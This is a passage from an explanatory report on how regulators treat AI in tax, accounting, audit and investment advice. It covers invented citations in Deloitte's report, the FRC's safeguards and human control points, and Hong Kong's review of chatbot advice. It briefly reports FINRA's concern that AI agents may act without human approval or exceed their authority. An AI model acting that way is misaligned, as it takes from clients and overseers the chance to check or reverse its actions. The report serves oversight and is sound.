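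This comes close to requiring a check of every output. It covers private memos to clients as well as filings, with no exception for small matters. Practitioners must also understand the technology's limitations, and Accounting Today's *IRS rolls out introductory AI guidelines for tax practitioners* adds that those in charge of a firm's tax practice must take reasonable steps to ensure the firm has adequate procedures.

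The alert is less legally binding than its wording suggests, because it explains existing duties. Stromsem (2026), in *OPR Guidance on Use of AI in Tax Practice*, calls it broad and general despite some specific requirements. To discipline a practitioner, the office would have to show that the practitioner breached the circular, for example its duty of diligence. The practitioner could argue that checking a sample of 500 AI-sorted receipts was diligent enough, even though the alert seems to require more.

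She would have more trouble arguing that she had simply trusted the tool. Circular 230 presumes that a practitioner who relied on another person's work was diligent if she took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. An AI system is not a person, so the presumption, on its ordinary meaning, does not help her. *Tax ethics and use of generative AI systems*, an article in the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) magazine The Tax Adviser, notes that the circular does not address reliance on tools.

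Section 1.4 of the AICPA's tax standards names AI among the tools it covers, alongside tax software and research publications. The Tax Adviser's *Tax ethical standards in data protection and reliance on tools* explains that members must use appropriate professional judgement and care when they rely on a tool, and that relying on one does not relieve them of their responsibilities. Since 1 January 2024, the standards have applied to all AICPA members who provide tax services. The Tax Adviser's *Technology and tax standards* notes that many state boards of accountancy have adopted all or part of them as licensing requirements, so a breach in those states could put an accountant's licence at risk.

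An American accountant who handles a client's tax dispute may therefore be subject to both sets of rules. If she uses AI to draft a letter to the IRS, the standards let her decide how carefully to check it, but the alert tells her to check all of it, and she would be wise to follow the alert.

### Deloitte Australia's report

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte Australia for about A$440,000. Deloitte had reviewed the system that penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also attributed a quotation to a court judgment that does not contain it.

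The department published a corrected version in October. It cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127 and disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the first version had not mentioned. Deloitte did not publicly confirm that the tool had invented the sources, though language models are known to invent sources. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

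The public facts do not show whether someone at Deloitte checked the references badly or nobody checked them at all. Checking them properly would have been easy, because searching for a book title requires no knowledge of welfare law and a reviewer could have gone through the whole list in a day or two. The department also had the report before it was public and did not catch the errors.

Deloitte was doing consultancy work, not auditing accounts or giving tax, legal or financial advice, so the special rules for those activities did not apply. A consultant with no professional membership could have written the same report without being subject to any accountants' code. But APES 110 covers the professional activities of members of the accounting bodies generally, so it would have bound any member responsible for the work. She would have had to decide whether the tool's output was appropriate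 for a government report, and it is hard to see how she could have done so without looking up the sources. On APESB's reading, she would also have had to verify the information and should have declared the use of AI.

APESB soon drew attention to these duties in *The ethical use of artificial intelligence by professional accountants*, which it issued on 30 October 2025. In the same week, it listed reviews of two series of its standards and guidance to take account of AI.

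Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, and no professional body appears to have announced a disciplinary finding over the report. A partial refund is a mild penalty for a large firm, although the publicity probably did Deloitte more harm. The refund and the publicity both depended on an outsider noticing the errors. Rudge could do so because anyone can look up a published reference, but in the factory example the auditor is the only outsider who can open the company's contracts file.

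## Auditing: what regulators expect when AI does audit work

The factory owner's auditor may have an AI tool read the contracts file instead of reading it herself. If the tool misses the letter that ended the large contract, she could accept the same wrong figure as the directors. Auditing standards require her to gather enough reliable evidence to support her opinion, whatever tools she uses. Most of what regulators have written about AI is non-binding guidance on meeting those standards.

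The fullest guidance comes from the FRC, which issued it in March 2026. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), no other audit regulator had previously published guidance on generative and agentic tools. The FRC was codifying good practice rather than responding to bad audits it had found. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists current and potential uses, including matching documents to samples, checking the arithmetic in accounts, translating documents and classifying contracts.

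### Three risks to an audit

The FRC is concerned with three risks: a tool's output may be deficient, an auditor may misuse a sound output, or the firm's methodology may not comply with auditing standards.

Deficient outputs can come from the faults of language models, such as hallucinations and omissions, or from the instructions and documents people give them. For example, an auditor might have a tool compare each of a company's controls with set criteria and then add up the results. If nobody tells the tool to look for weaknesses that several controls share, it may rate the whole system too highly. An auditor might also upload last year's memo as background when some of it is no longer true.

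Misuse happens when the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from a correct output. For example, a tool might correctly find and summarise the leases in a set of contracts. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole set may never look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

A firm's methodology is the manual that its audit teams follow. If the manual gives too much weight to an AI procedure, a team can follow the manual exactly, use a tool that works as intended, and still do an inadequate audit. This risk is the hardest to notice from inside a single audit, because nobody on the team has made a mistake. The FRC wants methodology specialists to work with developers throughout a tool's development.

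### Four safeguards and how they trade off

Against deficient outputs, the FRC describes four kinds of safeguard.

**Design** covers how the firm builds the tool. Developers can split a long task into steps, make the model cite a source for each statement, use ordinary software for calculations, and set fixed rules, such as requiring totals to agree.

**Certification** is how the firm establishes that a tool works before auditors rely on it. The firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so a model that summarises minutes well needs a separate assessment before it selects contracts. Suppliers seldom disclose what they trained a model on, so testing the outputs matters more. Tests can include ordinary cases, unusual ones and cases that probe known weaknesses. The firm may need to certify the tool again if an update materially changes its performance.

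**Staff education and governance** means teaching auditors when a tool is suitable, how to instruct it and which errors to expect, and setting rules for its use.

**Human review and oversight** means that people check the final output or intervene while the tool is running.

A firm decides how much confidence it needs in an output, then combines these safeguards to reach that level. It needs to rely more on one safeguard when the others work less well.

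| Situation | Likely effect on human review |
| --- | --- |
| The tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it | Review can be less extensive |
| Tests often reveal errors, or it is unclear how staff will use the tool | Review should be more extensive |
| Auditors write their own prompts | Review may need to be more extensive, because central tests reveal less about how the tool will perform |
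| The firm has not evaluated the sources the tool consults | Review may have to cover more |
| A few teams are trying the tool before full certification | Teams often carry out the ordinary procedure in full as well |

The FRC also allows a firm to accept a higher risk of errors from a tool if the AI procedure reduces audit risk by more than the alternatives would. Audit risk is the risk of giving a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. This is sensible because traditional procedures miss errors too. But the firm must estimate both how often the tool fails and how much the procedure helps, and it has a commercial reason to be optimistic about both.

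Small firms will find this system hard to operate. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Ian Pay, the institute's head of data analytics, notes that the guidance assumes that firms have teams of technology and methodology specialists, which small firms do not. Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, wanted advice on dealing with suppliers, because most AI in audit is built into software that firms already use.

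### Reviewers and control points

Whoever reviews an output must be competent to find its faults. The FRC thinks knowledge of auditing and accounting may be enough for some tools, but others need a specialist. Even an experienced auditor cannot review a translated contract on her own if she speaks no German. Knowing the company also helps. A reviewer who remembers that a customer threatened to leave last year is more likely to ask why that customer's contract still appears in a forecast.

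An adequate review should check for the errors the tool is known to make. If tests show that a summarising tool tends to leave things out, the reviewer has to read the source as well as check the citations.

Clark was disappointed that the FRC buried automation bias in a single paragraph of its guidance. The FRC mentions the bias elsewhere, but mostly tells reviewers to be aware of it. It advises firms to teach strategies for avoiding the bias but doesn't describe any.

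An agentic tool's early mistakes may no longer be easy to correct by the final review. The firm can therefore set control points where the tool stops and waits for a person to decide. The tool might stop when it finishes an intermediate result, proposes an action, or reaches a certain amount of time or activity.

Suppose an agent is checking whether customers owe what a company claims. The audit firm could make the agent stop after it lists the customers, before it emails any of them, and whenever it has failed to match 50 invoices to payments. At the first stop, the auditor compares the list's total with the ledger. If the agent has left out an overseas branch, she can correct the list before the agent tests it.

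Where to put control points depends on where serious errors are most likely and whether a person could catch them there. Adding more control points does not necessarily make the audit safer, because an auditor who has to approve every email may soon approve them all without reading them.

### Board minutes: the auditor reads them anyway

In the first of the FRC's two worked examples, a hypothetical firm builds a tool to summarise the board minutes its auditors read to learn about a company's year and spot risks. The tool divides the minutes into numbered passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year and combines the results. The prompts tell it to cite the passage behind every statement and to include anything that might be relevant. Specialists write and test the prompts, and auditors have to use them.

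The auditor must still read the minutes herself to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. She looks more closely at the cited passages where the summary contradicts what she knew about the company or affects her assessment of its risks.

Suppose the minutes run to 300 pages and take ten hours to read. If the auditor also spends half an hour on the tool's summary and an hour on its citations, the job takes eleven and a half hours, and the firm has to pay for the software. The tool saves her time only if she reads the pages that seem unimportant more quickly, but any matter it wrongly omitted will be on one of those pages.

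The better argument for the tool is that it may flag something the auditor would miss. A customer's complaint in March and a late payment in September might seem unremarkable separately, but a summary of all the meetings could connect them. Finding such connections may well be worth an extra hour and a half, but a firm that buys the tool mainly to cut hours will be tempted to cut back on the reading that makes it safe.

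The example does not specify whether the auditor reads the minutes or the tool's summary first, and the order also matters. If she starts with the minutes, she forms her own view before seeing the summary, but she cannot use the summary to decide where to concentrate.

The hypothetical firm considers a more complex tool that might make a full reading unnecessary. It decides that current models may not be consistent enough and that its simpler arrangement is more efficient. The full reading also lets the firm certify a tool that makes more mistakes than it could otherwise accept. As models improve, another firm could reasonably choose differently.

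### Contract review: nobody checks each classification

In the second example, the auditor relies on the tool much more. She wants evidence that a company has recorded its revenue correctly, and would normally test a sample of its contracts. The firm's tool reads all of them and selects those most likely to cause errors.

The tool works in stages:

1. It extracts terms that may indicate risk. Some are clear, such as a right to a refund. Others need interpretation, such as whether the company has promised a customer one service or several.
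2. It evaluates the terms that need interpretation, using a separate prompt for each type of risk.
3. Ordinary software adds up a risk score for each contract.
4. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold, and she can see which terms led to its selection.

Suppose a refund right scores 30 points, an unclear promise to the customer scores 40, and the threshold for testing is 60. A contract with both features scores 70, so the auditor tests it. If the model wrongly classifies the promise as clear, the contract scores 30 and she may never open it. A threshold of 25 would catch this contract, but also every other contract with a refund right.

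The firm chooses the threshold by working backwards from the reasonable assurance it needs, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence that revenue is not materially wrong. It estimates how much of this assurance will come from other procedures and how much the tests on selected contracts will add, then works out how good the selection must be. Technical staff set the points from experience, and the certification team tests the tool on contracts from different sectors.

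The auditor does not have to check the tool's classification of each contract. The firm's methodology requires her to consider whether the selection as a whole fits what she knows about the company. She must also watch, while testing the selected contracts, for signs that the others are riskier than they seemed. The example therefore comes close to replacing checks of each output with advance testing of the tool.

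One control point depends on the model itself, which refers a contract to the auditor when it has low confidence about a term. The firm tests some ambiguous contracts to check whether this works, but the model will not refer a contract if it misreads a term with high confidence.

The auditor's own tests may not reveal these mistakes either, because she tests only the contracts the tool selected. The example does not require her to open a few low-scoring contracts at random, though this would take little work and give her some direct evidence about the ones the tool did not select.

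### What firms record and monitor

The FRC's *AI in audit* (June 2025) explains what the regulator expects firms to document in their central files and what it expects in the file for each audit.

| Kept centrally | Kept on the audit file |
| --- | --- |
| What the tool does, how the firm developed it and why it chose the model | What the tool does and its purpose in this audit |
| When its use is appropriate | Why the team considered it appropriate here |
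| Why the firm is confident that it works | The version, any changes to the settings, and the data or prompts entered |
| What training is available and how staff can understand the tool's results | How the team used the output |

More of the documentation belongs on the audit file when a tool is bespoke. If auditors check everything a research tool produces against its cited sources, the firm may be able to document less about the tool. A chatbot that only answers questions about the firm's methodology may need no record on the audit file. The list has no separate entry for how someone checked an output, but a firm that wants to show that its reviews were real would be wise to add one.

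The same guidance gives a good example of a check. An AI tool flags some journals (entries in a company's ledger) because their values are unusual for their descriptions. The audit team finds that the values are correct, then asks why the tool flagged them and realises that the unflagged journals might be the odd ones. It discovers that those journals have the wrong descriptions, although the transactions are genuine. The team would have missed this if it had only cleared the flagged journals.

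The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) looks at how the six largest UK audit firms certify and monitor automated tools, with or without AI. All six had a certification process that included testing, but some had no formal written policy. Two recorded a tool's limitations as part of certification, while the others said they would explain them in training or guidance. Some older tools had never been formally certified.

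Monitoring after release was weaker. Firms mainly counted how many teams were using the more popular tools, often for licensing purposes, and none formally measured whether the tools improved audits. They also tended to rely on each tool's owner to notice when it needed recertifying. One firm required recertification at least every three years, which could be far too long for an AI product whose supplier replaces the model every few months.

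The FRC collected this information in 2024, when the firms used generative tools only for purposes such as chatbots and not yet in audit procedures. Practice may have improved since. But if a firm still cannot tell whether a tool makes its audits better or worse, it has little basis for reducing human review.

### The United States

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has amended its binding standards to cover any analysis of electronic information with technology-based tools. The amendments set no special requirements for AI. They apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

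Under the amended standards, an auditor who uses a tool to pick out items for investigation must do more than clear them one by one. If the tool flags 400 of 90,000 invoices, for example, she must also consider whether they indicate a misstatement, a weak control or a risk she had not identified. If she uses the same analysis both to assess risks and to gather evidence, it has to be good enough for each purpose. She must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the company received from outside sources.

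The PCAOB's standard on supervision makes the engagement partner, who leads the audit, responsible for supervising the team and reviewing its work. How closely the partner supervises depends partly on the risks and on each team member's knowledge, skill and ability. An AI tool is not a team member, so the partner supervises the person who used it. That person may know accounting well but barely understand the tool, which is a reason for the partner to review the work more closely.

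In July 2024, PCAOB staff reported from conversations with audit firms and companies that firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research. Some firms told the staff that a person who uses a tool remains responsible for the result, and that work done with one should receive the same level of supervision and review as work done without it. The FRC's approach suggests that the same level will often be wrong. A poorly tested tool may need more review than a trainee's work, and a well-tested one less.

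American auditors have binding rules on what to do with the items a tool identifies, while British auditors have more detailed advice on whether to trust the tool.

Audits of private American companies usually follow standards from the AICPA. *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, from CalCPA, California's society of accountants, advises auditors to find out whether a tool makes exact calculations or predictions before they judge its reliability.

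### The international standard-setter

Many countries, including the UK, base their auditing standards on those of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). According to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026), the board consulted 243 people at eight meetings in late 2025. Participants expected AI agents to coordinate whole audits eventually, but considered keeping a human in the loop non-negotiable.

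In December 2025 the IAASB decided to issue non-authoritative guidance to help firms apply its existing quality management standards to AI. It argued that the standards are sound and that it can issue and update guidance faster than new requirements. IESBA has made a similar choice for its code of ethics.

The guidance will have four parts. The first explains concepts and how to assess risks. *International News*, from Singapore's accountancy institute, ISCA, lists it under 11 November 2026. The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* gives April or May 2027 for the part on how audit teams should use and oversee AI tools, and July or August for the part on monitoring. Until then, teams that want practical advice on checking outputs will have to look elsewhere, probably to the UK.

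Participants in the consultation also wanted regulators to interpret the standards more consistently. Non-binding guidance may not achieve this, but new standards take years. On 5 August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed changes to its standards on audit evidence, analytical procedures and responses to risk. Consultation on these changes runs until 15 December, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the end of 2027 for the final versions. The terminology is also unsettled, and the IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues and Proposed Actions* (2026) suggests that the project team might replace the term "automated tools and techniques" or define which tools it covers.

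### Can one model review another?

The FRC recommends using a second language model to review the first one's output where appropriate, because different models have different abilities and biases. It thinks even the same model can review its own work meaningfully if it is given a new prompt with different priorities. The second model might improve the output, reject it or refer it to a person.

How much a second model helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first model misses 10 of the 100 important clauses in a set of contracts. A second model that independently misses one in ten would find nine of those ten. But if five of the missed clauses are on pages too badly scanned for either model to read, the second will find only four or five. If the factory's cancellation letter is not in the folder, a third or fourth model will not find it, but a person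 might if she knows that customers usually write to the sales department.

The FRC classifies a second model as part of a tool's design, not as human review. A firm can use it as a reason to do less human review, since all the safeguards affect one another. It is unclear whether a second model could ever justify doing none. The FRC says some activity from each category "may be appropriate" for every tool, but does not require it. In the contract example, a person is still involved, but she looks at the selection as a whole.

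### Can a tool act for the auditor?

Auditing standards require "the auditor" to inspect documents, ask questions and evaluate evidence. Auditors have used software for some of this work for decades, and using it to add up ledgers is uncontroversial. Agentic tools make it harder to decide which work a person must do, because they can choose what to do next and interpret what they find.

Auditing standards appear to allow a tool to carry out a procedure but not to take over the auditor's judgement. Under ISA 220, the international standard on managing the quality of an audit, the engagement team consists of people. The partner may assign work to team members but must direct and supervise them and review their work, and remains responsible for the audit. Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that this responsibility does not diminish as tools become more autonomous.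 The audit file must also show who performed the work and who reviewed it. If an agent tests 5,000 invoices, the file should presumably name an auditor who understands what the agent did.

Some tasks are hard to place on either side of this line. Auditors must question managers about the risk of fraud. An agent could email the questions and summarise the answers, but it would probably miss a finance director's hesitation, which might be the most useful evidence. Auditors must also normally attend stock counts if the stock's value is material. A camera and an image-recognition system might count the boxes more accurately than a person, but the standard refers to attendance. The IAASB is revising its standards on stock and on confirmations from third parties, with final versions due in early 2028.

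### How much evidence comes from testing everything?

The FRC is cautious about treating evidence from a tool that examines every transaction as more persuasive than evidence from an auditor who tests 60, because the tool may reveal less about each item than a traditional test would. It says that a numerical comparison may be impossible and leaves auditors to weigh the evidence using professional judgement.

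Suppose a company has issued 10,000 invoices, of which 20 are seriously wrong. An auditor who tests 60 at random has only about an 11 per cent chance of finding any of the 20. A tool reads all 10,000 and flags 18 of the bad invoices along with 200 sound ones. The auditor tests those 218 and finds the 18 errors, so in this case the tool is far better than random sampling.

But she does not know these figures in advance. The firm may have found in certification that the tool catches 90 per cent of errors, but it tested the tool on other companies' invoices. If this company's staff have disguised the errors in a new way, the tool might flag only the 200 sound invoices. The auditor would test them, find nothing wrong and be unable to tell this company from one with no errors.

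Random sampling is weak in this example, but the auditor can calculate how weak. If she finds no errors in her 60 invoices, she can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 5 per cent of the 10,000 are wrong, whatever caused the errors, provided she would recognise any error in the sample. She cannot calculate a similar limit from the tool's results unless she knows how well it works on this company's data.

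Existing standards do not resolve the matter. Under the guidance in ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, testing specially selected items provides no evidence about the rest of the population. On a strict reading, testing the 218 flagged invoices therefore provides no evidence about the other 9,782. A firm could reply that the tool examined those invoices too, and that the absence of a flag is itself evidence. That is plausible if the firm has tested the tool thoroughly on similar data, but it is hard to say how much evidence the absence of a flag provides. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* includes a new definition of audit evidence, which may help settle what counts as evidence but is unlikely to quantify it.

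Until then, an auditor can combine the two methods by testing the flagged invoices and a random sample of the others. A sample of 60 from the 9,782 unflagged invoices would probably include neither of the two errors the tool missed in the first case, but it would very likely include at least one error if the tool had missed several hundred.

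## Investment advice in Hong Kong and the United States: review before the client sees it

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) wants a person to check a language model's investment advice before the client sees it, even though clients expect a chatbot to answer within seconds. The United States has no such rule for AI. Its regulators rely on general rules about supervision, advertising and advice, which require a person to approve only some communications in advance.

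Suppose a client has $50,000 in a savings account that pays 3 per cent a year. She asks her investment firm's chatbot whether to move it into the firm's bond fund, which yields 5 per cent, and mentions that she needs the money next year for a deposit on a flat. The chatbot tells her to go ahead because the fund pays more and her capital is protected. The second claim is false. If interest rates rose by one percentage point, a fund like this might lose about 6 per cent, or $3,000, while the higher yield would earn her only an extra $1,000 over the year. Even without the false claim, the fund would be a poor choice for money she needs so soon.

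### Why Hong Kong treats investment advice as high-risk

The SFC issued its circular on generative AI language models on 12 November 2024. It applies to SFC-licensed firms, such as asset managers and hedge funds, when they use a language model in their regulated activities, whether they built, bought or downloaded it. Firms can match their precautions to the risk, but the SFC generally considers it high-risk to use a model to provide "investment recommendations, investment advice or investment research to investors or clients", as Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024) reports.

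The SFC requires this review because a faulty answer may misinform clients or recommend an unsuitable product, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024). The regulator also worries that people will rely too heavily on answers that sound human, and that firms can easily deploy models without proper precautions because anyone can question them in plain language.

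The list of high-risk uses is not exhaustive, so a firm has to assess its other uses by considering what would happen to clients if the output were wrong. The wording makes no exception for professional investors, so an AI-written research note for a pension fund seems to count as high-risk too.

### What the circular asks for

Any language model needs validation before a firm approves it for use, and again after a material change. For high-risk uses, validation and monitoring have to improve factual accuracy to a level that suits the use. Where practicable, the people who validate a model should be separate from those who developed it. They should test the whole process that turns a client's question into an answer, including any system that retrieves documents for the model. For example, the bond fund chatbot might mislead the client by accurately summarising a factsheet that is two years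 old.

According to Debevoise, a firm whose supplier reveals little about its model must still assess whether the output is appropriate for the firm's purposes and, as far as practicable, whether the supplier manages the model's risks effectively. The SFC also tells firms to be wary of products marketed as eliminating hallucination, because these have proved to have limitations.

For high-risk uses, the firm must test whether the model gives consistent answers to differently worded questions with the same meaning. A tester could ask about the bond fund in 50 ways. If 46 answers include a warning that the client could lose money and four describe her capital as protected, the test has found a fault. If all 50 describe her capital as protected, the answers are consistent, and the tester can find the mistake only by comparing them with the fund's documents.

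The firm must also have a human review the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. A reviewer who knew the fund would strike out the claim about protected capital. But checking the facts is narrower than checking the quality of the advice. If the chatbot had described the fund's yield and risks correctly but still recommended it, the reviewer could have confirmed every fact and let the recommendation through. The SFC's code of conduct requires firms to recommend only suitable investments, so a sensible firm would have its reviewer check both accuracy and suitability.

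Law firms differ on how strictly the circular requires human review. Freshfields reads it as requiring a person to review all output before anyone acts on it. Clifford Chance notes that there may be flexibility depending on the use, and A&O Shearman expects the SFC to allow flexibility case by case. But A&O Shearman's example is the surveillance of communications, which sends no advice to clients, so the flexibility may not extend to a chatbot that gives unreviewed advice.

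Finally, the firm must tell clients every time they use a chatbot for advice that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be inaccurate. For lower-risk uses, a single prominent notice can be enough. None of these measures replaces the others. The firm must keep testing and monitoring a high-risk model even if a person reviews its answers, and it remains accountable for the output whatever precautions it takes.

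### Legal force and later changes

The circular took effect immediately, although the SFC promised to be pragmatic with firms that needed time to update their procedures. It is guidance on duties that firms already have, so departing from it is not in itself an offence. But the SFC can fine a firm, or suspend or revoke its licence, for misconduct or for no longer being fit and proper. A firm that ignored explicit advice about chatbots would find it hard to argue that it had acted with due skill and care.

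The circular also reminds firms of a duty that does have statutory force. Hong Kong's licensing rules require them to notify the SFC of significant changes in the nature of their business and services, and the SFC applies this to firms that intend to use language models in high-risk ways. It encourages these firms to discuss their plans with it while they are still designing the service, which would be the time to ask for flexibility on human review.

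The SFC does not appear to have amended the circular since. Its June 2026 circular on AI-enabled cyberattacks, which Charltons' *New SFC Requirements for Cybersecurity to Counter AI-enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes, refers back to the earlier circular, including the notification duty. In March 2026 Hong Kong's financial regulators also expanded a sandbox in which firms can try out generative AI with regulators' support. They addressed the announcement, HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026), to securities firms as well as banks, insurers and pension trustees.

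### How FINRA decides what a person must approve

In the United States, a firm that sells securities to the public is usually a broker-dealer and belongs to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is an industry body that writes binding rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. Rule 2210 governs communications with the public and divides them by audience.

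| Type of communication | Who receives it | Must someone approve it before use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | Generally yes |
| Correspondence | No more than 25 retail investors within 30 days | No, but the firm needs procedures for reviewing it |
| Institutional communication | Only institutional investors | No, if the firm has suitable written procedures for supervision and review |

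Under FINRA's rules, the person who approves a retail communication must be a registered principal, a supervisor who has passed the relevant qualifying examination. The principal's qualification must cover the product being described. For example, a principal who is qualified only for mutual funds and variable insurance products may not approve material on a business development company. In its circular, the SFC expects responsible staff to be competent but does not require whoever checks the chatbot's answers to hold a specific qualification.

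Some retail communications need no prior approval, including posts in interactive online forums and general market commentary that does not promote the firm's products.

Under Rule 2210, the need for prior approval therefore depends mainly on how many people receive a communication, whereas the SFC considers what the model is doing. A principal must normally approve a routine brochure for 26 retail clients, but not a letter advising one client to move her life savings. The firm must still have procedures for supervising such letters.

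A separate SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest, covers the quality of the advice. A broker-dealer that recommends a security or investment strategy to a retail customer must use reasonable diligence, care and skill and have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest. FINRA confirms that this applies to recommendations made with AI. The rule does not require a person to read a recommendation before the customer sees it, but a firm would struggle to show a reasonable basis for advice that ignored the client's need for a deposit next year.

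### FINRA's guidance on generative AI

In May 2024 FINRA added two answers about AI to its published questions and answers on Rule 2210. A firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them, so they must be fair and balanced and contain no false, misleading or promissory claims. Chatbot messages can be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and the number of recipients. FINRA did not explain how a firm should count recipients when a chatbot words each answer differently.

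FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) followed in June and created no new requirements. FINRA considers its rules technology-neutral, so they cover AI features in other companies' software as well as tools a firm builds itself. Firms should evaluate a generative tool before deploying it and make sure they can still comply with the rules. FINRA also said that firms using AI to review staff emails should address the model's reliability and accuracy in their supervisory procedures. This implies that AI may do some of the review, at least of correspondence, whereas in Hong Kong a second model could help the human reviewer but not replace her.

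On 9 December 2025 FINRA published its 2026 annual oversight report, which tells firms what its examiners have found. The report expanded FINRA's material on generative AI and discussed AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Its suggested practices include formally approving new uses, testing thoroughly, and monitoring prompts and outputs. Goodwin (2026) lists "human-in-the-loop validation" as an example of monitoring, along with keeping logs and tracking which model version is in use. FINRA thus presents a human check as one possible method, whereas the SFC expects it for high-risk uses.

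FINRA worries that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, mishandle sensitive data or leave a trail that is hard to audit, as InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports. An agent that moved the client's $50,000 into the fund would do more harm than a chatbot that only recommended it, because she would have no chance to reconsider. FINRA's annual report creates no new rules either, but its examiners will probably look at how firms manage AI in practice in 2026, according to GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*.

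### Investment advisers and the withdrawn SEC proposal

Firms that charge for investment advice often register with the SEC as investment advisers instead, and FINRA's rules do not apply to them in that capacity. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for both kinds of firm on predictive data analytics, meaning technology that predicts or steers what investors do. The rule would have required firms to find conflicts of interest in such technology and eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests ahead of its clients'. If the chatbot had learned to favour the bond fund because the firm earned higher fees on it, disclosing the fees would not have been enough.

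Critics objected that the definition was wide enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. It said that any future rule would need a new proposal, and it does not appear to have issued one. The proposed rule concerned conflicts of interest rather than accuracy, so a firm could have complied with it without anyone reading the chatbot's answers.

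Advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. They must give advice in the client's best interest, which for a retail client means making reasonable inquiries into her finances and goals. They must also avoid conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. A client can agree to a limited service but cannot waive the duty altogether. Advisers must have written compliance policies, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer.

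Breaching these duties can be expensive. In January 2025, two firms in the Two Sigma hedge fund group agreed to pay $90 million in penalties after the SEC found that they had left known weaknesses in their investment models uncorrected for years. The SEC brought the case without needing a rule about AI, but it acted long after the firms first found the weaknesses, which is the usual drawback of a responsibility rule.

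In 2019, the SEC also proposed requiring advisers to have an employee review and approve most advertisements before use. It dropped this requirement from the final marketing rules in 2020. Advisers may still require approval under their own policies, and many do.

### The bond fund question under both systems

In Hong Kong, a person should check the AI's answer before the client sees it, because the client has asked for advice. This is slow and expensive. If a firm receives 2,000 such questions a day and each check takes three minutes, it needs 100 hours of reviewing a day, or about 13 full-time staff. A client may also wait an hour for a reply and ask three more questions in the meantime.

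The firm could instead have the chatbot draft answers for a human adviser, who corrects them and talks to the client herself. Or it could limit the chatbot to facts about the fund, such as its fees and holdings. In 2018 the SFC decided that posting factual, fair and balanced material on an online platform should not in itself trigger the duty to ensure suitability, according to LeapRate's *Hong Kong SFC concludes consultation on online platforms*. By the same reasoning, purely factual answers might not count as advice, but the decision was about posted material, not a system that replies to one client's question.

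A third option is to let ordinary software make the recommendation. The SFC's *Guidelines on Online Distribution and Advisory Platforms* (2018) contain a chapter on robo-advice that covers client profiling and the supervision and testing of algorithms. Testing suits a program with fixed rules, because the firm can find out in advance what the program will recommend to, for example, a client who needs her money within a year. The language model would only collect the client's answers and explain the recommendation. It could still explain the recommendation wrongly, so the firm would need to ask the SFC whether a person must check the explanation.

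For an American broker-dealer, Regulation Best Interest applies because the chatbot has made a recommendation. Whether a principal must approve the answer in advance depends on how many retail clients receive it. If the chatbot composed the answer for this client alone, it looks like correspondence, and nobody has to read it first. If the firm wrote a standard answer about the fund and the chatbot gives it to 40 retail clients in a month, it is a retail communication, and a principal must approve it before the first client receives it. The firm would generally also have to file it with FINRA because it promotes a mutual fund.

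| What might need a check in advance | Hong Kong licensed firm | US broker-dealer | US investment adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each answer | Yes, if it gives advice, unless the SFC allows flexibility | No, if it is correspondence | No |
| A standard answer | Yes, but approving the text once may not be enough | Yes, if it is a retail communication and no exception applies | Only if the firm's own policies require it |
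| The system | Yes, through validation and tests with varied prompts | Yes, through evaluation before deployment | In practice yes, to meet the fiduciary duty and compliance rule |

The second row is uncertain for Hong Kong because a reviewer may see the possible answers but not the client's question. If she approves 200 standard answers and the model only chooses between them, a person has checked every sentence a client might read, but nobody has checked whether the chosen answer fits the question. A correct description of the fund's yield could mislead a client who asked whether she could lose money.

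### Conversations and rules written for documents

A principal can approve a brochure before clients read it, but a chatbot writes its answer only after a client asks a question. The answer's meaning may also depend on the client's earlier messages. For example, "Yes, that should be fine" is harmless in reply to a question about opening hours but dangerous in reply to one about a house deposit.

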